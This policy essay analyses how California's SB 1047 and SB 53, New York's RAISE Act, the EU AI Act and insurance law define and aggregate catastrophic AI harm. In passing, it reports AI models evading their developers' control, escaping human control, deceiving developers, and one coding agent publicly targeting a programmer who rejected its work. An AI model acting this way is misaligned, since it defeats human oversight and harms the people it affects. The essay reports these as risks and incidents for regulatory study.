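The American definitions began with SB 1047, a California bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against "critical harms". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and in 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill about disclosure. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

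The table shows how the thresholds changed, with New York's RAISE Act and a model bill from 2026 for comparison.

| Text | People | Money | Which events count together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | $500 million in damage, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | Not specified |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime | $500 million in damage, for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones |
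| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | More than 100 dead or injured | Over $1 billion in damages | Not specified |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A "single incident" |
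| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | A single incident |
| ARCH Act, model bill, July 2026 | At least 100 dead, or at least 500 with substantial injury or illness | Over $1 billion in property damage | For deaths and injuries, one event or twelve months; for property, twelve months |

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the first version of the bill counted a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon only if it caused mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure only if it caused at least $500 million in damage. A cyberattack that killed hundreds of people but caused less damage than that would have had to qualify under a final clause covering other threats of comparable severity.

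The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that supported the bill, objected to this in a letter the committee quotes. It called $500 million "remarkably high" and said developers would find it extremely hard to assess in early tests whether a model could do that much damage. It asked Wiener to drop the figure and also count property damage from weapons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that by June the bill also counted mass casualties from cyberattacks and autonomous crime. That draft kept the $500 million figure but would have adjusted it each year for inflation, much as Swiss Re adjusts its thresholds.

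The June text did not define "mass casualties". In emergency medicine, a mass casualty incident is one with more patients than the available staff and equipment can handle, so the phrase could have brought in a version of the disaster agencies' test. But nothing in the bill suggests that its drafters meant this, and the phrase is also common in everyday English, so this is only a resemblance.

The same draft's definition of critical infrastructure is a better example of shared wording. It covers assets, systems and networks, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety. US federal agencies use almost the same words, and two sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen them independently. But the wording comes from security policy and describes what an attacker might hit, so it doesn't help to decide how much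 harm makes a catastrophe.

SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number, which was 100 in the July 2025 bill. That bill also required the involvement of a listed "dangerous capability", such as helping somebody else carry out a cyberattack. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" or evades the control of its developer or user. The imagined attack would probably have fallen under the July bill but not the enacted law if human hackers had planned it and used a model as an assistant, even with losses of $3 billion.

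The final bill also dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" and "rights in money", and it excluded falls in the value of shares. The sections "One event or many small harms" and "Which harms count" discuss what these changes do.

These changes narrowed the definition, but lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widened it. An incident with 70 deaths would not have met the July threshold but does meet the enacted one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, but did not mention the lower threshold. Supporters may have accepted "single incident" in return for the lower number, but that is a guess.

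The committee had little time to explain, because the amendments were printed only the week before the hearing. In one place, the committee's analysis still describes the financial threshold as damage to "rights in money or property". The opening summary refers to "more than 50 deaths", although the definition also counts people with serious injuries.

### Where the numbers came from

California's committees named their sources for several other parts of these bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted definitions of artificial intelligence from a federal statute, the US standards agency NIST, the OECD, the EU and California's privacy regulator. It said its own version combined NIST's wording with the international one. The committee also noted that SB 1047 used the same computing-power threshold as President Biden's executive order on AI, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Wiener said the figure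 was chosen because no model had yet been trained with that much computing power, and nobody could rule out dangerous capabilities at that size without testing.

The committees' analyses contain no such source or reason for $500 million, 100 people, 50 people or $1 billion. Neither Wiener's statements nor the letters quoted in the analyses explain the figures. The Future of Life Institute complained that $500 million was too high but didn't suggest where it came from. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies criticised the use of computing power and revenue to decide which companies the bills covered. In the passage of his veto message that the committee reproduces, Newsom also objected to choosing models by size and cost, but did not mention the amount of damage.

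Anthropic, the one large developer among SB 53's listed supporters, described the risks only as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". Private negotiations might explain the numbers in SB 53, but no documents support the claim that California took them from insurers, disaster agencies or risk registers.

The Assembly committee explained why SB 53 covers some kinds of harm and not others. After his veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy, and they recommended that legislators concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee presented SB 53's list as a response to that advice: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful supervision, and escape from human control. The committee thus expressly credited the experts for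 the kinds of harm, but their recommendation doesn't explain the threshold of more than 50 victims.

Like the older definitions in Swiss Re's *sigma* and China's accident classes, SB 53 lets an event qualify through either harm to people or financial loss. However, legislators who wanted to cover both deaths and economic damage would probably have arrived at this arrangement anyway. Most other features suggest that SB 53 was not based on *sigma*. Unlike SB 53, Swiss Re adjusts its money thresholds for inflation, sets separate thresholds for the dead and the injured, and counts people who lose their homes.

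The drafters borrowed much more visibly from criminal law. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 included a test of whether a model's conduct would be a serious or violent felony under California's Penal Code if a human had done it. SB 53 lists murder, assault, extortion and theft. Criminal law suits a law about machines that act by themselves because it already names most of the worst things a person can do. But it leaves gaps, since a model could cause a disaster through a mistake that would not be a crime if a human made it. If a model gave a water company bad advice about chemical doses and sixty people died, the deaths would exceed the threshold, but the mistake might not fit any entry on the list.

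SB 1047 had a final clause for other grave harms of "comparable severity", which might have covered such a mistake. SB 53 has no equivalent. Congress made a similar choice in 1988, when it removed "or other catastrophe" from the federal list of major disasters. There is no sign that California followed that example, but the effect is similar. Companies can tell more easily what the law covers, but the law may miss a disaster that nobody thought to list.

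The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill that any state could adopt. It would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill expressly takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 security law, and declares developing frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that courts have long applied to work such as blasting with explosives. It counts deaths and injuries separately, as Swiss Re and China do, but gives no source for its numbers.

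### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the bill targeted disasters that kill or injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damages. By July, SB 53 contained the same two figures.

The first version of RAISE resembles SB 1047 too closely for the similarity to be a coincidence. Both use the term "critical harm" and require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 1047 covered an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, and RAISE required "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk.

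It is less clear whether California then took the figure of 100 from New York. The Assembly committee compared SB 53 with RAISE and found that the bills define risks similarly, but it did not say that either took its numbers from the other. The same campaigners and researchers were following both bills, so a common adviser is as likely an explanation as direct copying.

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended act replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", the term in California's SB 53, and adopts SB 53's thresholds. It is the clearest case of one American AI law copying another's definition of catastrophe. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. SB 53 uses the same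 two amounts. The version of RAISE that passed in June 2025 had allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which The Paypers describes as similar to the other two laws. Its main addition is yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require them. California had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped them from SB 53.

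Copying has a practical advantage, because a company that operates in every state can use one assessment for several laws. But when states copy a number, their agreement is little evidence that the number is a good one. New York's adoption of California's figure of 50 doesn't justify the figure if California had no particular reason for choosing it.

### The European Union's two terms

The EU's AI Act does not define catastrophe. Its nearest equivalents are "serious incident", which applies after harm, and "systemic risk", which applies before it. Neither requires more than one victim or a minimum loss.

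The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the definition of a serious incident. An AI system must directly or indirectly cause one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

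A wrong dose that kills one patient would qualify as a serious incident, and so would a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus. The category is useful for collecting reports of harm, but it cannot separate catastrophes from other serious accidents. It could also treat a very large disruption less seriously than the American laws do. If engineers restored power and water two weeks after the imagined attack, a lawyer could argue that the disruption was not "irreversible". The forty deaths would still make the attack a serious incident, but without them its classification might depend on property damage.

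Here the OECD borrowed from the EU. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a "serious AI incident" with the AI Act's, which they reproduce in an annex. They made small changes, such as requiring a breach of rights to be serious. They also drew on the UN and the Red Cross to add a higher category, "AI disaster", which the AI Act does not have.

The Institute for Law & AI also points out that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a medical chatbot. When they later added rules for the general-purpose models on which companies build such products, they left the definition unchanged. This may matter most for an incident inside a developer's laboratory, where a model could escape control before anyone had built a product with it or suffered one of the four harms.

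Those later rules cover systemic risk, which the AI Act ties to the most capable general-purpose models and to effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through products built on a model. Insurers worry about the same pattern when they calculate accumulation risk, since a fault in one model could affect thousands of companies at once. This similarity does not establish that legislators borrowed the idea from insurance unless a drafting document shows they had insurance in mind.

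The AI Act does use numbers, but they describe the model instead of the harm. By default, the EU treats a model as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. California's expert group, in a passage the Assembly committee quotes, explains that regulators can also consider other evidence, such as whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model. A developer can check these figures before any harm occurs, whereas it can only guess how many people its model might kill. But computing power is an indirect sign of danger, and more efficient training could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

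The committee names the AI Act as one of the inspirations for SB 53, but only for deciding which developers the law covers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also resembles SB 53. It concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and SB 53 covers all of these except manipulation. But California can't have taken weapons and cyberattacks from the code, because both were already in SB 1047 in March 2024, more than a year before the EU published it.

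### California's emergency agency

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have sent incident reports to California's Attorney General, who enforces the law in court. The enacted version sends them to an existing disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires, floods and earthquakes.

The office has more to do than collect reports of critical safety incidents, which the section "Public health and nuclear safety: act on the warning sign" describes. It must also:

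- run a system through which members of the public can report incidents;
- receive summaries from the largest developers, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally;
- restrict access to reports about internal use to staff who need to see them.

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review every critical safety incident report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. It may also decide that following a federal rule satisfies part of SB 53, if that rule is at least as strict.

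The committee does not explain why legislators chose this office, but the choice has some advantages. The office already exists, whereas SB 1047 would have created a new Frontier Model Division under its own board. It also has experience passing urgent information between cities, counties and state departments. And a developer might speak more openly to an emergency agency than to the Attorney General, who could sue it. The Attorney General can still seek a fine if the developer fails to report.

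Handling an AI incident requires different knowledge from handling a flood. Someone has to judge whether a model really deceived its developer, or whether a summary of a company's tests omits something important. The Assembly committee seems to have recognised a limit of this kind when it explained that reports of imminent danger go to the police or another suitable authority because they can respond in ways the office may not be able to. Industry groups worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the reports. They asked for "ironclad safeguards" and called the three-month schedule unnecessary.

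SB 53 gives a role to California's Office of Emergency Services but doesn't adopt the test that emergency managers use. SB 1047 had come closer. Under the Assembly committee's June 2024 draft, the Frontier Model Division would have had to describe which AI events would probably amount to a "state of emergency" under section 8558 of California's Government Code. An advisory committee would have told the governor when it might be necessary to proclaim one.

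That section applies to disasters and extreme dangers that are, or are likely to be, too large for any single city or county to control with its own services, staff and equipment. It is California's version of the capacity-to-cope test. The bill's citation of it is the only explicit reference to disaster law in the state bills compared here. The citation would have applied to the governor's emergency powers, not to the definition of critical harm, so developers would still have used the thresholds of mass casualties and $500 million in damage.

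The governor can still proclaim an emergency over an AI incident under the ordinary law. But SB 53 does not require anyone to decide beforehand which AI incidents would justify doing so. If a model disabled the computers of several hospitals, the Office of Emergency Services might have to decide during the emergency whether the incident qualified.

### What the laws left out

British officials give each acute risk a likelihood score as well as an impact score. SB 53's test is only whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and SB 1047's was whether it was "unreasonable". Neither test corresponds to a percentage. If one developer put the chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe at 1%, and another put the chance for a similar model at 0.01%, both could publish honest assessments and disagree about whether the risk is material under the law. Courts can clarify such terms over time,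 but that usually takes a series of disputes. If AI catastrophes are rare, as everyone hopes, courts will have few cases to learn from.

The American definitions also do not state what period a forecast should cover. The British register covers the next five years for accidents and the next two for attacks, while the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act calls for estimates over 30 years. The choice of period greatly affects the estimate, since a danger with a constant 1% chance of happening each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. SB 53 sets how often developers must send summaries about internal use, but not what future period those summaries must cover. The ARCH Act includes periods, such as twelve months for adding up deaths and five years of liability after a developer releases a model's weights. These limit which past harms count and do not set how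 far ahead anyone should forecast.

Legislators had some reason to leave both out. A statutory figure such as 1% over five years would look precise, but developers might have no reliable way to tell whether they were above or below it. The section "Whether the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can be stated" examines that problem.

SB 53's definition leaves out capacity to cope. Sixty serious injuries count the same in Los Angeles, which has dozens of hospitals, as in a mountain county with one. This is sensible for a developer, which can't know in advance where its model will do harm or how many ambulances will be nearby. It makes less sense for an emergency agency, which has to decide where to send help. The law could have kept a fixed number for the developer's duties and asked the Office of Emergency Services to judge local capacity after receiving a report.

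The laws also set a single threshold, whereas older systems have several levels. China has four classes of accident, the British register has five impact scores, and nuclear officials use seven levels. Under SB 53, an incident with 51 serious injuries and one with a million deaths are both catastrophic. The EU's "serious incident" is even broader, since it starts at one death. Of the AI definitions discussed here, only the OECD's has a separate level for events that might overwhelm a society.

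SB 53 allows for levels in one place, the thresholds that the largest developers must publish for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. These may include "multiple-tiered thresholds". A company could, for example, set one level for a model that helps a trained biologist and a higher one for a model that helps a beginner. But each company designs its own levels, so one developer's second level may not match another's.

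## One event or many small harms

Suppose that thousands of companies use AI agents to pay their suppliers, and that a flaw in one popular model leads the agents to send money to thieves. Over four weeks, 10,000 firms lose $200,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice the amount in California's SB 53, but the law counts only losses from a "single incident". If the flaw is the incident, the thefts amount to a catastrophe. If each firm's loss is an incident, there are 10,000 of them, and each is one five-thousandth of the threshold. (The example assumes that the model's conduct is on the law's list and that stolen money counts as property, which the section "Which harms count" examines.)

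Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 has no provision for combining incidents. Legislators made it harder to add up losses from separate incidents when they dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from an earlier draft.

In insurance, aggregation means treating several losses as one event because they share a cause, a time or a place. Insurers have fought over it in court for decades, because the number of events can change how much a contract pays for the same damage.

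### What counts as one occurrence

Business property policies usually set a deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder bears) and a limit (the most the insurer will pay) for each "occurrence". Suppose a company has a deductible of $1 million and a limit of $50 million, and a storm damages ten of its warehouses. If the damage is $2 million at each, the insurer pays $19 million when the storm counts as one occurrence and $10 million when it counts as ten, because the company then bears ten deductibles. If the damage is $20 million at each, the insurer pays the $50 million limit for one occurrence and $190 million for ten. The company is better off with one occurrence when the loss at each warehouse is small and with ten when it is large, but neither the company nor the insurer knows the size of future losses when they sign the contract.

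The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to a dispute of this kind. Silverstein Properties had won a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center, and that July it had obtained about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. The damage was far greater than that. The company and the other owners could collect up to $3.5 billion if the attack was one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if the two planes made it two.

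When the World Trade Center was attacked, only one of its insurers had issued a final policy, and the temporary contracts left "occurrence" undefined. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, a 2003 ruling reproduced by OpenJurist, the appeal judges looked for a definition in the drafts the parties had exchanged. Silverstein's broker had sent many insurers a form that counted all losses from one cause or "one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, whenever and wherever they happened. The judges held that, under that wording, the crashes of two hijacked planes sixteen minutes apart were one occurrence because they were part of a single plan.

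Travelers, another of the insurers, had used its own form, which did not define "occurrence". Silverstein argued that an occurrence was the direct physical cause of a loss, so two planes made two occurrences. It cited a 1959 New York case in which the court counted two accidents after the walls of two adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart in the same heavy rain. In 2003 the judges found that the word had no uniform meaning in New York law and left a jury to decide what Silverstein and Travelers had intended.

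According to Judge Walker (2006) in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*, jurors found that nine companies and twenty syndicates at Lloyd's of London had accepted the broker's form, so they owed only one payment. They found that nine other insurers had agreed to terms that made the attack two occurrences. Business Insurance (2007) reports that the one-payment finding applied to $2.41 billion of the cover and the two-occurrence finding to $1.13 billion, so Silverstein could collect at most $4.68 billion. It had recovered about $4.6 billion by the final settlement, which ended nearly six years of litigation.

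The broker had written its broad definition to help Silverstein avoid paying several deductibles. With a loss this large, the same definition protected the insurers, which Walker called a "perverse effect". The attack counted as one occurrence under some contracts and two under others, so investigating it more closely would not have settled the question. The phrase "single incident" in SB 53 could lead to the same kind of dispute.

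Murray (2009), in *The Law of Describing Accidents*, lists similar disputes over defective pipes, food poisoning, arson and police brutality. Most American courts count occurrences by their cause, which Murray argues produces inconsistent results for very similar facts. Murray would instead have courts count losses as separate occurrences only if they were statistically independent, meaning that knowing about one doesn't help predict another. Insurers can predict their total claims because their customers' losses are normally independent in this way.

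Under this test, the thefts from 10,000 firms would be one occurrence, because the flaw raised the chance of a loss at all of them together. The test suits AI well in that respect. But it requires data on how losses normally occur, and Murray acknowledges that unforeseen phenomena are a problem for it. A new kind of AI failure could easily be unforeseen.

### Time limits on a catastrophe

A rule that treats all losses with a shared cause as one event could keep adding losses for years. Reinsurance contracts often prevent this with an hours clause, which counts only losses within a set number of consecutive hours. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamental* gives typical periods of 24 hours for a tornado, 72 for a windstorm, and 168 for a flood in the United States or 504 for one in Europe. According to Seeger's *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract*,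 the insurer that bought the reinsurance can choose when the period starts, so it can pick the period with the largest losses.

The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that such contracts first require the losses to arise from one event, one catastrophe or, less commonly, one originating cause, and then apply the time limit to those losses. Insurers treated the four hurricanes that hit Florida in 2004 as four occurrences because more than 72 hours separated each from the next. Robert Hartwig, an economist at an insurance trade group, said in a news report reproduced by Proskauer that all four would probably have counted as one occurrence if they had struck within 72 hours.

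Hours clauses work well for storms, but Covid-19 spread for months. Covéa, a British insurer, paid claims from nurseries that had closed on government orders from March 20, 2020, and then claimed on its own reinsurance. Keoghs' *Covid-19 a catastrophe for reinsurers but just the one catastrophe* explains that Covéa had to show losses of more than £10 million from one catastrophe, so it needed to combine many nurseries' claims. The contract had a 168-hour clause and did not define "catastrophe".

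The reinsurer, UnipolSai, argued that the losses had not come from a catastrophe and that, even if they had, only a week of each closure could count. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in 2024. *UnipolSai Assicurazioni SpA v Covéa Insurance Plc*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 7KBW, reports that the court accepted the outbreak of cases in Britain just before the closures as a catastrophe. A nursery's loss counted if it began within the 168 hours, even if it grew afterwards.

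English courts first considered the meaning of "catastrophe" in this case, according to HFW's *Reinsurance catastrophes and hours clauses*. When a contract refers to an "event" or "occurrence", courts usually ask whether the losses have enough in common, for example in time and place. BCLP's *The Covid-19 pandemic and catastrophes in reinsurance contracts* notes that a "catastrophe" need not pass this test. The choice of word can therefore decide whether a slow, widespread harm qualifies.

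In April 2026, an English judge reached a result between treating an insurer's losses as one event and treating them as thousands. The insurer, WRBC, had paid for conferences, exhibitions and sporting fixtures cancelled during the pandemic in England and six American states. Most of the losses were too small for WRBC to claim individually. 7KBW's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited* reports that the judge did not accept a combination of government measures in each place as a single event, but accepted that one measure could be. He grouped most of the losses in each place around that place's first restriction on large gatherings. WRBC recovered about $49.5 million plus interest.

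Insurers do not consistently favour combining losses or keeping them separate. In another Covid-19 case in 2026, described by Stewarts, insurers argued that one €10 million annual limit covered all the businesses that had claimed. The businesses replied that each could suffer a separate loss, even from the same outbreak, and the court rejected the insurers' argument. These insurers wanted the losses combined so that a maximum would apply to the total, whereas Covéa had wanted its losses combined to pass a minimum.

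### How many incidents the model flaw would make

The table shows how several of these rules apply to the thefts from 10,000 firms if the losses are spread evenly over the four weeks and across five countries.

| Rule | Number of incidents | Loss in each | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine everything with a shared cause, as in the broker's form | 1 | $2 billion | Yes |
| Combine losses within 168 hours | 4 | $500 million | No |
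| Combine losses within each country | 5 | $400 million | No |
| Count each firm separately | 10,000 | $200,000 | No |

Lawyers could defend any of these readings of "single incident". A developer's lawyers could argue that legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" because they did not want a long series of thefts to count. The Attorney General could reply that a flaw in one model is a single incident, and is no less serious when the losses are spread across many bank accounts.

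The choice matters before anyone loses money, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks. A developer that counted each customer's loss separately could leave this kind of theft out of its assessment, while one that read the law more broadly might spend months testing for it.

### One model, many policyholders

How events are counted also matters financially because of accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many of an insurer's policies. Suppose one insurer covers 500 of the firms and pays them $100 million in total, and its reinsurance covers losses above $20 million from one event. The insurer recovers $80 million if the flaw counts as one event, but nothing if each theft counts separately.

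Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments. Elsewhere they give the same figure as the three companies' share of the market for business access to models through APIs, which is a narrower measure. They also say nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents depend on these companies. The figure is good evidence that the market is concentrated, but it doesn't show how much one failure would cost. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that insures AI, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

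AI agents can share points of failure other than their model providers. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing services that agents run on. Agents from different developers may also use the same protocol to connect to other software, and a weakness in it could affect nearly all of them. A single court ruling that made companies liable for more of their agents' mistakes could raise losses across the market, even if every model worked as before.

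Losses may also be smaller than market shares suggest. Each provider offers several families of models, which do not all fail in the same way, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Frequent updates can remove a weakness before many attackers use it. Trout and colleagues found that attacks on weaknesses common to all agents had so far been demonstrations and had not caused a major loss. But a backup helps most when a model stops working. In the example, the agents keep working while they pay the wrong people, so a firm might not know it needed to switch.

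Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and excluding failures at the model provider. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts could instead state when several AI losses count as one. A policy might specify, for instance, whether similar false answers from one bad dataset are a single loss. This would be clearer than leaving judges to apply tests of time and place to software.

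### Adding up incidents with the same root cause

Gomez and colleagues report that EU rules already require financial firms to add together related incidents that share a root cause. These rules supplement the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and cyberattacks at financial firms. The thresholds for a major incident include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a cost above €100,000.

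If a faulty update caused twelve outages at a bank and each cost €10,000, no single outage would reach the financial threshold, but together they would cost €120,000. The bank can add up these losses because it can inspect its own systems and accounts. An AI developer may find a flaw in its model but not know how much it cost 10,000 customers, so a similar rule for AI would need a way for customers to report their losses.

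Gomez and colleagues included a version of DORA's rule in their own framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. It has eight criteria:

1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. The incident requires immediate action because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, somebody took model weights, or the developer lost control.
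4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents within a set period, in which case officials assess them together.
5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic").
6. Containing it requires countries to coordinate.
7. It has done permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

An incident that meets criterion 3, or that is severe enough and crosses borders, goes straight to international coordination ("escalate"). "Alert" means sharing information or offering support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The researchers applied the framework to ten incidents, then changed details of each to find what would alter the result.

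| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users make sexualised images of people without consent, with xAI's Grok | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
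| Suspects allegedly plan an attack with the poison ricin; AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
| An army reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign | Escalate |
| A network of websites feeds pro-Kremlin disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |

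The framework worked best for incidents that had a clear start and were severe on their own. It worked less well for the Grok images and the psychological harm, where each case looked minor. At the peak, users made about 6,700 of the images an hour. The researchers rated the severity of one image at 2 or 3 and the whole pattern at 4 or 5. Both incidents reached "escalate" only because criterion 4 allowed the researchers to assess many images or conversations together.

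The severity scores are less convincing. The paper reports that both groups of cases passed the severity test, which requires level 4, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining categories. The escalations therefore seem to have depended on the researchers' judgement that the harm was severe. Adding up cases does not help much if the scale has no suitable measure for distress or humiliation.

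Gomez and colleagues were also testing their own framework on incidents they had chosen. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different answers, and they recommend exercises with a wider group. Ten incidents can show where such rules fail, but are too few to estimate how often they do.

### Harms with no clear start

A standing condition is a harm that is already happening across a population, with no clear start or end and no separate incidents to add up. Gomez and colleagues give psychological harm from chatbots as an example. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of them would have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, so the figure does not measure how many people it harmed. But if the chatbot made even a small share of them seriously ill, that could be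 far more than 50 people.

SB 53's phrase "single incident" is a poor fit for a harm made up of many small ones, because nobody can say when the incident began. Such a harm is also always present in many countries, so an international rule that required an alert whenever it was present would produce alerts every day, and officials would soon ignore them.

Gomez and colleagues propose to monitor standing conditions against a tolerance, as banks do with fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses rise above a set level. For AI, the proposal has three steps:

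- agree on common categories of harm, so that figures from different developers are comparable;
- monitor those harms continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies;
- set the rise, or the level, at which a developer must report.

Developers have not yet reached the first step. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has studied conversations that could weaken a person's control over their own life. Anthropic found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions, though it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The companies' figures cover overlapping subjects but cannot be added or compared.

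Suppose regulators set ChatGPT's reporting threshold at 0.10% of weekly users. A model update that raised the share from 0.07% to 0.10% would affect about 200,000 more people, and OpenAI would have to report it. Regulators could then ask what had changed, without having to prove which of those people the chatbot had harmed.

A tolerance's weakness is that it accepts any harm below it. If the share stayed at 0.07% for ten years, nothing would trigger a report, although hundreds of thousands of people might show these signs every week. That number could also double as ChatGPT gained users, even if the share stayed the same. Regulators would need a limit on the total as well as the share, and a separate policy for reducing harms that never rise suddenly. British officials already treat chronic risks separately from acute ones for a similar reason.

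### The case for a single-incident rule

One advantage of a narrow rule is that when a single event causes all the damage, investigators can usually trace it to a particular model and action. When harm accumulates over months, other causes contribute to it. A firm that lost $200,000 may have ignored a warning, or an employee may have helped the thieves. Investigating 10,000 such losses could take longer than the developer has to act on the findings.

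The rule also limits what a developer has to predict. If bad advice from a model cost each of its 200 million users $6, the losses would total $1.2 billion. Few people would call that a catastrophe, and almost any popular product could cause losses on this scale. A law that added up every small loss would turn a duty about extreme risks into one about ordinary product quality, which consumer and contract law already cover.

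These are good reasons to limit aggregation, but they do not justify counting each victim separately. A rule could combine losses only when they came from the same identified flaw within a fixed period, which would exclude most ordinary bad advice. The thefts from 10,000 firms would count as one $2 billion incident if the period were 30 days but would not reach the threshold if it were 168 hours, so legislators would have to choose the period with slower harms in mind. The ARCH Act's twelve-month period for property damage would cover the thefts, but also many harms that are harder to trace.

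A court ruling on "single incident" would settle the meaning in California, but it could take years, because a suitable case would probably arise only after a large loss or a challenge to a developer's risk assessment. New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase, but courts there could read it differently. California's Attorney General could issue guidance sooner. It would not bind a judge, but a few worked examples, including one in which a single flaw harms many customers, would show developers which losses to add together. The legislature could give a firmer answer by adding the shared cause and the time limit to the definition.

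## Which harms count

Even if a court treated the thefts from 10,000 firms as one incident, it would have to decide whether stolen money is a "loss of" property under SB 53. A harder case would be an attack that stopped a country's banks for a week but left every machine and account intact.

The older definitions range from PCS's, which counts only insured losses, to the British register's, which scores even public outrage. Among the AI definitions, SB 53 has one of the shortest lists, covering deaths, serious injuries and property damage. The EU adds harm to fundamental rights and critical infrastructure.

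The OECD's list is the broadest. In their notes to the definitions, Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, and hate speech and disinformation as breaches of rights. They classify harm to elections as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that treat elections as such, and as harm to communities elsewhere. They also count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, a much broader use of the word than is usual in law.

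### Physical damage and purely financial loss

The English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is a standard illustration of the difference. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal in a furnace. The metal lost £368 in value, and the factory lost the £400 profit it would have made on that batch. The factory also could not melt four more batches while the power was off, and these would have earned it £1,767.

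The court awarded the first two sums but not the third. The £400 followed from physical damage to the factory's metal, but the £1,767 was purely financial loss, because the metal the factory had not yet melted was undamaged. The factory recovered £768 of the £2,535 it had lost, although the cut cable caused all of it.

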